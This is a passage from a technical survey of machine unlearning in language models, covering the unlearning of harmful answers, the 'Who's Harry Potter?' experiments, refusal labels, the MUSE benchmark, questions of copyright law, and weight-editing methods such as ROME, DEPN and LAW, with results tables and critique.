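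The experiment used harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, and normal ones from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The table shows results on 200 harmful questions that the models had not been trained to forget. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output. Quality is a reward model's score for answers to normal questions, and higher is better.

| Model | Version | Harmful answers | Diversity | Quality |
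|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Original | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| | Without random answers | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| | All three terms | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| OPT-2.7B | Original | 52.5% | 0.81 | −3.61 |
| | Without random answers | 4% | 0.27 | −3.28 |
| | All three terms | 4% | 0.22 | −2.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 51.5% | 0.36 | −3.34 |
| | Without random answers | 1% | 0.96 | −4.25 |
| | All three terms | 3% | 0.17 | −3.44 |

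The method nearly eliminated harmful answers, even to new questions, but mostly replaced them with blank space or nonsense. With all three terms, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 mostly repeated a single character. Yao and colleagues accept this, arguing that one harmful answer can lose a company more trust than many good ones earn. Normal answers changed too. Llama 2's normal answers scored about the same for quality, but their similarity to the original model's answers fell from −0.42 to −1.32, on a scale where higher means closer.

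Yao and colleagues' best-known claim is that their method gets better results than RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in about 2% of the computing time, using only bad examples. In RLHF, the usual way of making a chatbot behave, people write or rank answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to score well. In tests on OPT-1.3B, RLHF gave harmful answers to 7.5% of new harmful questions and the three-term method to 7%, a difference of one question in 200. On the questions used in training, RLHF did better, at 4% against 6%. The version without random answers gave clearly fewer harmful answers than RLHF on both sets, but it did so by writing mostly repeated characters. The saving in time is impressive, but the performance is more fairly described as "comparable", the word Yao and colleagues use in later conference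 slides.

The method also uses normal questions and answers, so "only bad examples" needs qualifying. It doesn't need good answers to the harmful questions, which are expensive because people usually have to write them. Even this saving matters less than it seems, because a single stock refusal costs nothing to write. With the sentence "I can't assist it" in place of the random answers, OPT-1.3B gave harmful answers to only 3% of new questions, and its output was readable.

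They used the same update to stop models reproducing *Harry Potter* and to reduce false answers to misleading questions. The share of false answers to new questions fell from 45–60% to 8–13%. Without becoming better informed, the models learned to recognise the misleading questions and mostly replied with almost nothing, which the test did not count as false.

### Unlearning or alignment?

Making a model polite, unbiased or unwilling to help with a crime is usually called alignment, which raises the question of whether these methods are unlearning. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) grant that alignment can be framed as "behavior level" unlearning, and mention Quark and the three-term method as examples. But they exclude it from their benchmark because they consider alignment a separate field, and cover only the kind of forgetting that the right to be forgotten requires. Yoon and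 colleagues later went further and wanted to reserve the word "unlearning" for data removal.

The experiments give this objection considerable support. Neither the toxic comments used to build a task vector nor the harmful answers used in the three-term method need to come from the model's training data. Yao and colleagues say they are not trying to match a retrained model's behaviour. Their method is close to ordinary refusal training with gradient ascent added when it uses a stock refusal instead of random answers. They exclude Quark from unlearning because it needs examples of good output, but that rule would also exclude the refusal version of their own method.

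Liu and colleagues defend the broader use of "unlearning" and present it as an alternative way to align a model. Users and testers can supply bad examples much more cheaply than people can write good ones. The three researchers who developed the three-term method also worked on this survey, so its view is hardly independent. Still, a company that wants its chatbot to produce fewer insults has little reason to care which field the method belongs to.

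If a company tells a user that its model has "unlearned" her address, she may reasonably think that her data is gone, but none of the experiments in this section tested for that. Even for toxicity, a low test score may not last. Liu and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning can undo earlier unlearning, and developers fine-tune their models often. Xu and colleagues concluded in 2026 that existing evaluations still do not establish that a removed influence stays removed after later updates.

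## Can a model forget Harry Potter and other copyrighted text?

Relabelling means training a model on substitute answers. Substitutes are harder to choose for a novel than for abusive questions, which a chatbot can answer with almost anything harmless, because a model that has forgotten Harry Potter should still be able to continue a sentence about a boy called Harry in sensible English. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) therefore worked out a replacement for nearly every token in the books and fine-tuned a model on the replacements.

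"Who's Harry Potter?" reports poor results from gradient ascent. In the text "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is", the next word is "Harry". Gradient ascent makes "Harry" less likely here, which mostly damages the model's handling of the phrase "my name is". In "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so making "Ron" less likely just makes "Hermione" the most likely next word.

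### Making the replacement labels

Ideally, each label would be the token that a model with no knowledge of the books would predict. Eldan and Russinovich had no such model, so they estimated its predictions.

1. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chatbot, further on the books and on synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" copy has Harry Potter on its mind. Given only "His best friends were", it continues with Ron and Hermione.
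2. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Harry" became "Jon". The original model then read the books with these substitutes in place and predicted every next token.
3. The program marked down the tokens that the reinforced copy favoured, and took the highest-scoring token that resulted as the label.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on the real text, with the real names, and these labels. The model learned to continue "Harry Potter studies" roughly as it would continue a sentence about Jon.

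The third step compares the two models' logits:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{base}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here v_base holds the original model's logits and v_reinforced the copy's. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula leaves a token alone unless the copy likes it more than the original does. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. With made-up logits, and leaving the name swap aside, the sentence "Harry went back to class, where he saw" might give:

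| Next token | Original | Reinforced copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 − 5 × 1.0 = 5.0 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.3 | 9.5 − 5 × 0.8 = 5.5 |
| his | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The label is "his", which could lead to "his friends". But the formula can fail when the copy has memorized a scene too well. If the copy has memorized that Harry meets Hermione here, it may lower the logit for "Ron" to 9.8, so "Ron" keeps its original score of 10.0 and becomes the label. The name swap helps here because a model given text about Jon and Tom is unlikely to predict "Ron".

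Swapping names could teach the model to contradict itself. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", for example, the second "Harry" would get the label "Jon". To avoid this, the program ignores a name's later appearances in the same block of text and lowers the scores of substitutes it has already used.

### What the fine-tuning achieved

The final fine-tuning took about 150 steps. This used about one GPU hour according to the paper's abstract, or two according to the main text, which gives 30 minutes on four GPUs. Both figures are tiny compared with the 184,000 GPU hours used to pretrain Llama 2, but neither seems to include training the reinforced copy.

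To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and graded the model's continuations for "familiarity". A continuation gets 1 point for a name or detail unique to the books and 0.2 for a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt did not suggest. The familiarity score is the average number of points per prompt. A second score adds up the probability the model assigns to telltale next words, such as "magic" after "Harry Potter studies".

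| Test | Original | 20 steps | 60 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, continuations | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.763 | 0.760 |
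| WinoGrande (who a pronoun refers to) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.657 |

A final familiarity score of 0.007 means about two clear references in 300 continuations. The largest loss on the seven general benchmarks was 2.6 percentage points. Both parts of the method seem to have mattered. Without the name swap, familiarity fell much less, and the model could still name Harry's best friends. With the name swap alone, the researchers could match the familiarity score, but only with larger losses on general benchmarks, such as 0.54 on HellaSwag.

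The new model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. But it could still complete a sentence with "Mudblood", the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents, and it included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich argue that such leaks reveal nothing beyond what is on Wikipedia.

They also acknowledge that Harry Potter may be an unusually easy target. The books are full of invented words, which are simple to find and replace, whereas a history textbook consists mainly of ordinary words and real names. Qiu and colleagues add that training on substitute answers often weakens a model in general, because much of the text to be forgotten has nothing to do with the target. Some later methods therefore train only on the tokens related to the target.

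### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

If a model forgets John Smith's address and invents "9876 Main Street" instead, it could harm anyone who lives there. Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023) therefore used a refusal as the training label in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*.

They chose five answers at random from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, for the model to forget. If "Rudyard Kipling" was one of them, the model had to stop answering questions such as who wrote the poem "If". They paired 16 questions for each answer, 80 in all, with "I don't know." They mixed these with ordinary questions and correct answers, at a ratio of 15 to 85, and used the mixture to train a small LoRA adapter for LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's responses to new questions, in per cent.

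| Questions | Model | Correct | "I don't know" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | Original | 74.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| | After training | 7.0 | 74.3 | 18.7 |
| To keep | Original | 49.9 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| | After training | 49.8 | 10.2 | 40.0 |

Both of the usual side effects appear here, but they are milder than the percentages alone suggest. The model still gave some other answer, possibly an invented one, to 18.7% of the questions it should have refused, down from 26.0% before the training. It also refused 10.2% of the questions it should have answered, but its share of correct answers hardly changed, so on balance the refusals replaced wrong answers. Many users would call that an improvement.

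The ordinary questions were essential. When Ishibashi and Shimodaira left them out, correct answers to the questions to keep fell to 11.8%.

A small experiment on Julius Caesar shows how hard it is to decide where a refusal should stop. The trained model named Cleopatra when a clue described her only as the last ruler of her line in Egypt. When the clue also mentioned her relationships with two powerful Romans, the model replied with a question mark. Ishibashi and Shimodaira count this as a success because Cleopatra is connected to Caesar, but a student revising for an exam on ancient Egypt might disagree.

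In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and make a good refusal the whole aim. They argue that a model that has never come across something should say so, and that an unlearned model should do the same. This is reasonable to want from a chatbot trained to admit ignorance, but it is a poor description of language models in general. When asked about material it was meant to keep, the original LLaMA got half of the questions wrong and never answered "I don't know".

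In their method, the model writes its own refusal for each question before unlearning starts. The refusal should mention the subject without revealing anything about it, for example by saying that the model has no information about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. An editing method then changes the model so that it gives this reply. The editing methods come from research on correcting single facts.

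Twenty people rated Llama 2's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. For WISE, one of the editing methods, tailored refusals raised the score for fitting the question by 0.39, to 3.21, but lowered the score for trustworthiness by 0.23, to 2.93. WISE still scored higher on both than the older unlearning methods in the comparison. Without tailored refusals, WISE cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.82 to 0.28, but this forgetting only partly held when GPT-4 reworded the questions, and the overlap rose to 0.46.

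### How much Harry Potter was left?

Eldan and Russinovich published their model and invited others to look for anything it still remembered. Two groups soon found a good deal.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) begins with a test of whether a model was trained on a given text. Text that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, so the test's score, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens. If the two least likely tokens in a ten-token sentence have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the score is (−4.61 − 3.00) / 2, or about −3.8. If the model was trained on the sentence and assigns those tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4.

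They cut the first four books into about 1,000 chunks of 512 words and compared the scores from the original and unlearned models. For 188 chunks the two scores were within about 15% of each other, which suggested that unlearning had changed little. They gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each of these chunks and had it write 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated 5.3% of the continuations at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story.

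This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers picked the chunks where unlearning was most likely to have failed, and they did not test the same openings on a model that had not been trained on the books. Given 200 words, such a model might sometimes predict what happens next.

Their quiz questions are more convincing. They generated 1,000 and used the same comparison to pick out 103. The unlearned model correctly answered that Hagrid's giant spider is called Aragog and that "Accio" summons objects. Some of its correct answers named the wrong source. Asked about "Alohomora", it answered that the spell unlocks doors, but placed it in a series called "Magic for Good" by John G. Hartness. The fine-tuning had apparently broken the spell's link to Harry Potter but left its meaning intact.

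*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the unlearned model with the original more systematically. The unlearned model still showed substantial forgetting, with a familiarity score of 0.09, 77% lower than the original's. Prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions raised the score modestly. Providing the opening lines of the first book or a plot summary also raised it modestly, even though neither was meant to contain the answers.

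The results were different on a set of 1,239 trivia questions written by GPT-4. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions, and most of the gap between the models disappeared when it only had to choose between two answers.

Lynch and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A high familiarity score requires words such as "Hogwarts", which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid, but the model can answer "A" or "B" without them. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate with the unlearned model as with the original.

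The model retained less than a quarter of Harry Potter when tested for familiarity, but all of it when tested with short-answer trivia. The trivia result should count for more because the aim was to make the model forget the content, not merely the vocabulary.

Evidence from other languages is mixed. Lynch and colleagues translated the familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the unlearned model still scored lower than the original, although Llama 2 did poorly in both languages even before unlearning. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of an unlearned model explaining in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape are. Both findings can be true, since a model may know less on average in Russian and still answer the simplest questions.

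The unlearned model had also forgotten things it was supposed to keep. Its familiarity dropped in four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. General benchmarks hardly cover these subjects, which is probably why Eldan and Russinovich found so little damage.

### Reciting a book and knowing its story

None of these researchers tested whether the model could recite the books word for word. Eldan and Russinovich counted references, Shi and colleagues compared storylines, and Lynch and colleagues mostly asked about facts. A model might forget the plot of a novel but still be able to recite its text, or the reverse.

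*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately. The benchmark has two collections of text. In the first, a model must forget the Harry Potter books (1.1 million tokens) but remember articles from a fan-written wiki about them (0.5 million). In the second, it must forget one set of BBC news articles (0.8 million) and remember another (1.6 million).

MUSE started with 7-billion-parameter models that had not seen these texts and fine-tuned them on all the texts. It also fine-tuned a second version of each model on the retain set only, which provided a retrained model for comparison that the earlier Harry Potter tests lacked.

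MUSE has six criteria. The first three concern the owner of the data, and the others concern the developer.

- **Recitation.** The model reads the start of a passage and continues it. The score is the overlap with the real continuation, from 0 to 100.
- **Knowledge.** The model answers questions about the text, and the score is the overlap with the right answers.
- **Privacy.** An outsider should not be able to tell that the model ever trained on the text.
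- **Utility.** The model should still answer questions about the retain set.
- **Scale.** Utility should hold up when the forget set grows.
- **Repeated requests.** Utility should hold up when several requests arrive one after another.

The privacy test uses Min-K% Prob to separate the forget set from similar text that no model has seen. Its accuracy is a number called AUC, which is about 0.5 when the test can't tell the two apart. The leakage score compares this with the retrained model:

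$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. An AUC near 0 means the forget set still looks familiar to the model, and gives a score near −100%. An AUC of 0.97 means the forget set looks less familiar than text the model has never seen, and gives a score of about +106%. Either result reveals the deletion, so the best score is zero.

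Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. Six used either gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation (NPO), alone, with further training on the retain set, or with a KL penalty on that set. The seventh subtracted a task vector. The eighth is called "Who's Harry Potter" but uses only part of the original method. It blends the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned model and a reinforced copy, without swapping names or training on new labels. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about the model that Eldan and Russinovich released. The table shows the results for the books.

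| Model | Recitation | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5% | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2% | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3% | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8% | 22.8 |
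| NPO + KL penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |
| Blended probabilities | 18.0 | 55.7 | +56.5% | 63.6 |

In the last row, blending removed most of the model's ability to recite the books but almost none of its ability to answer questions about them. Similarly, on the news articles, NPO with retain-set training cut recitation from 58.4 to 1.2 but knowledge only from 63.9 to 54.6.

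The scores of zero don't show successful unlearning, because even a retrained model scores 14.3 for recitation and 28.9 for knowledge. Any two pieces of English prose share some words, and the wiki answers some of the knowledge questions while others are easy to guess. The two methods that scored zero on everything but privacy had wrecked the model. Gradient ascent on the news articles came closest to passing the privacy test, at 5.2%, but its utility there was also zero. The KL penalty was the most sensible compromise, with recitation and knowledge both near the retrained model's, but its utility on the books was at least 40% lower than the retrained model's.

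Gradient ascent, NPO and their variants reduced the model's utility more as Lee and colleagues increased the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens of news. Utility also tended to fall with each new request when they divided the same articles into four batches. In the earlier GPT-Neo experiments, by contrast, splitting 128 short passages into batches protected the model. Each batch of news contained about 30 times as much text as all 128 passages together.

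### Which kind of forgetting would copyright require?

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but not facts or general ideas, so nobody can own the idea of a school for wizards. In 2008, a New York court applied this distinction to a fan's printed encyclopedia of the Harry Potter books. It held that authors cannot stop others from publishing reference guides to their work, but it blocked this one for copying too much of J. K. Rowling's wording.

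For copyright, whether a model can recite a book matters far more than what it knows about the book. A model that prints a chapter on request is a substitute for the book, whereas one that can name Hagrid's spider is doing roughly what a reference guide does. The law can also protect distinctive characters and detailed plots, so a model that writes an unauthorised sequel may infringe without repeating a sentence. Even so, making a model forget who Harry Potter is goes well beyond what the law would normally require.

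Some researchers now test only for copying. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) gives a model the first 200 tokens of passages from the books and scores how closely it reproduces the rest, as a sign of possible copyright leakage. Copying is the right thing to measure, but an average score can hide cases a court would care about, such as a model that recites one chapter perfectly and nothing else.

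Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but not most of the other books they tested. Developers rarely disclose which books they train their models on. Shi and colleagues applied their test for detecting training data to GPT-3, using excerpts from 100 copyrighted books. For nearly 90 of the books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data. The test makes mistakes, but results this lopsided are hard to explain by chance.

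Removing a book's text from a model's answers doesn't settle whether the developer was allowed to copy the book for training. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use. The writers who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. The judge treated the company's collection of pirated books separately, and unlearning could not have undone that copying.

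Courts have also disagreed about whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics, because simple prompts produced the lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", since its weights do not store the pictures it was trained on. If only the output can infringe, an unlearning method that reliably stops recitation may be enough, but if the weights can infringe, the developer has to remove the text from them.

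Liu calls this kind of unlearning "access revocation", as if the owner had lent the data and wanted it back. He doubts that it can work fully, because *The New York Times* could ask a developer to remove its articles but could not list every page that quotes or paraphrases them. He suggests that paying owners may often be better than trying to remove data a model has already been trained on. Anthropic's dispute with the authors ended in a similar way in September 2025, when the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but not to make its models forget the books.

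## Can facts be located in the weights and edited out?

Knowing which weights hold something would help a developer remove it from a model. In most of the methods described so far, the training loss determines which weights change, though Yu and colleagues used gradients to choose the weights that contribute to gender bias. In model editing, researchers start from a single fact, such as the city where a building stands, look for the weights tied to it, and change only those.

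### Feed-forward layers as a store of facts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and every layer adds two things to that list. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Leaving out some scaling, it computes

$$m=W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,h)$$

where h is the hidden state, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and σ is a simple function applied to each number.

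In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat W_out as a lookup table. The first matrix turns the hidden state into a "key", and W_out returns a "value" for that key. After the model processes "Space Needle", the key should identify the tower, and the value should add stored information about it, including its city. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

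### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out which layers do this. It runs the model three times on the same sentence. The probabilities here come from an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The program saves every hidden state.
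2. The program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but puts back one saved state, for one token at one layer. If the probability rises to, say, 0.4, that state carried much of the missing information. The program tries this for every token and layer.

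Noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward output on that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts as it processes the last token of a name.

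To measure the feed-forward part, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten, so the trace identifies a region of the model rather than a single layer.

### The ROME edit

Meng and colleagues then tested their theory by editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes W_out in one middle layer.

1. **Find the key.** The model reads "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and the program averages the keys it produces on the last token of the name.
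2. **Find the new value.** The program searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. A KL penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the tower stays a tower. No weights have changed yet.
3. **Write the pair into the matrix.** The program calculates the change to W_out that returns the new value v* for the key k* and disturbs other stored pairs as little as possible:

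$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

W is the old matrix, and C records which directions keys usually point in, estimated from Wikipedia text. Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each and C is the identity matrix, so we can ignore it. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), its old value is (1, 0) for Seattle, and its new value is (0, 1) for Paris. Λ is then (−1, 1). A building with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, because its key is perpendicular to the Space Needle's. The value for a building with the key (0.6, 0.8) shifts by (−0.6, 0.6), which is 60% of the change from Seattle to Paris.

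Meng and colleagues measured how much edits spill over to other facts using CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this to 40.4%.

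Each edit works in only one direction. Changing how a model completes "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". A developer who deletes Ana Ruiz's address would therefore need a second edit to stop the model from naming her when someone asks who lives there.

### From replacing a fact to deleting it

ROME needs a new answer to write into the model, and a deletion request doesn't provide one. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) therefore change the goal of the second step. They choose the value either to make the model produce an empty reply such as "dummy" or to make the true answer as unlikely as possible. The second option has the same aim as gradient ascent but changes only one matrix.

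They also set a stricter test of deletion. A fact counts as deleted only if the answer is missing from a short list of B candidates that somebody can extract from the model:

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i\in C_i\big]$$

Here y_i is the true answer to question i, C_i is the list of candidates, and N is the number of facts. With B = 20, a phone number that always appears among the 20 candidates doesn't count as deleted, since a stalker could call all of them.

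The main experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Patil and colleagues deleted facts it could output correctly, one at a time: 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. All the answers were single tokens. They drew candidate answers either from intermediate predictions in the model's inner layers, which requires access to the weights, or from its answers to reworded questions, which any user can collect. The table shows the results for ROME on CounterFact with 20 candidates.

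| Goal of the edit | Recovered from inner layers | Recovered by rewording | Change in accuracy on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| True answer unlikely | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| False answer | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 points |
| No clear prediction in any chosen layer | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |

All four kinds of edit had changed the model's direct answers almost exactly as intended. The true answer was easiest to find in the inner layers when the edit gave the model a false one, which is what ROME was built to do. The empty-reply edit did worst with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. With that combination, 89% of the "deleted" answers on zsRE were still recoverable.

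The last row shows Patil and colleagues' best defence, which also removes the answer from the predictions of inner layers. It nearly stopped attackers from recovering the answer from those layers, but did nothing against reworded questions. Including reworded questions in the edit helped only when the attacker used exactly the same wordings.

Some of these recoveries may be lucky guesses. Given 20 attempts, even a model that had never heard of the Autonomous University of Madrid would probably name Spain. The main results don't separate such guesses from real traces of the fact, so the true failure rate is probably somewhat lower than the table suggests. But guessing can't easily explain 89%, and a phone number would be very hard to guess in 20 attempts.

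### Switching off privacy neurons

In a feed-forward layer, a neuron is one of the numbers that make up the key. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the neurons that contribute most to private text and switched them off. They used BERT-base, a model that fills in hidden words and has about 37,000 such neurons.

To score a neuron, the program raises it in 20 steps from zero to its normal value β while the model predicts a private detail Y from its context X. At each step it measures how strongly the probability of Y responds:

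$$\mathrm{Att}(w)=\frac{\beta}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P\big(Y\mid X,\,w=\tfrac{j}{20}\beta\big)}{\partial w}$$

If a neuron's normal value is 2 and the probability rises by an average of 0.3 per unit, its score is 0.6. The program then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. If there are several passages to forget, the program chooses neurons by a vote, with each passage's votes based on its neuron scores.

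Wu and colleagues trained BERT on the Enron emails and tried to remove 20 phone numbers it had memorised. They measured exposure, which is high when the model ranks the real number near the top of all possible ones. Among about a million (2²⁰) possible numbers, the top-ranked one has an exposure of 20 and the 1,024th has 10. They measured utility by perplexity on other Enron emails, where lower is better.

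| Model | Exposure | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the emails | 1.58 | 25.23 |
| Trained on the emails | 15.74 | 3.07 |
| After switching off 200 neurons | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| Trained with differential privacy | 3.12 | 5.43 |

Switching off about 0.5% of the neurons moved the real numbers roughly 60 times further down the ranking, with almost no loss of utility. The numbers were still much more exposed than in a model that had never seen them.

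The evidence that these neurons store the phone numbers is weaker. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons achieved about half the reduction. The effect also depended on the prompt. Exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 after "Contact me at", the wording in the training emails, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 after "My phone number is". A drop of 0.45 is little protection, although Wu and colleagues call the effect robust because exposure fell for every prompt. With 1,000 phone numbers, switching off 2,000 neurons lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03 and raised perplexity to 3.81.

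Most of the privacy neurons were in the top three of BERT's 12 layers, whereas causal tracing had pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The models and the kinds of information differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that all memories are stored in the same layers. *SIMU* (2025) also cautions that much of the work on locating important weights used models like BERT, and that researchers have hardly explored whether that work applies to models that generate text.

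### Removing facts by the thousand

ROME edits one fact at a time, and DEPN works poorly on 1,000. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove tens of thousands of facts. Their method, LAW, also changes W_out in the feed-forward layers, but without writing in a replacement answer.

Ideally, LAW would recalculate the matrix from every key and value except those of the unwanted facts. Nobody has a list of everything a matrix stores, so it looks instead for a change Δ that scrambles the unwanted facts and leaves ordinary text alone:

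$$\max_{\Delta}\;\|\Delta K_w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2}\le\beta$$

K_w holds the keys of the unwanted facts, and K represents the keys of general text, again estimated from Wikipedia. β limits how much the edit may disturb other text. LAW starts from a MEMIT edit that makes the model end its text where the answer should be, and then improves on it. Before changing each layer, it checks which facts remain in the model and targets only those.

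The largest test used 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, of which GPT-J knew 40,182. The table shows how many of these it still got right, and its average accuracy on three tests of other abilities.

| Method | Facts still known | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 65.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 16.7% |
| MEMIT | 25.4% | 64.4% |
| LAW | 13.9% | 63.9% |

LAW left about 5,600 facts in place, which is a good result at this scale, but much of it is due to MEMIT. In a smaller test on GPT-2 XL, LAW left 88% of the known facts in place when it started from a random change, and only 0.1% when it started from MEMIT's change.

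Wang and colleagues' tests don't quite support their conclusion that knowledge and reasoning can be separated, since one of the three tests consists of school science questions, which require both. The team also counted a fact as gone if the answer didn't appear in the next ten tokens. Patil and colleagues' edits also changed the model's direct answers, but many of the facts could still be recovered. LAW needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and few novels or private emails come in that form.

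### Does finding a fact tell you where to edit?

ROME edits middle layers because causal tracing found facts there on average. Hase and colleagues checked whether this holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, edited each at several layers, and compared each edit's success with the strength of the trace at that layer.

Tracing results had almost no connection to editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger traces. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked. The results were broadly the same when the goal was to erase a fact. Across all the goals and editing methods tested, tracing never explained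 more than about three additional percentage points of the variation.

Tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, possibly because information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. It is more useful for choosing which token to target. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works best there.

The test measured only what the model answered. Overriding an outdated fact is good enough for correcting it, but when the goal is deletion, overriding could leave the original in place. That would fit Patil and colleagues' discovery of deleted answers in inner layers. For unlearning, it matters more whether changing the right weights makes the forgetting more lasting. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argued that it does, but in ordinary models nobody knows for certain which weights are the right ones.

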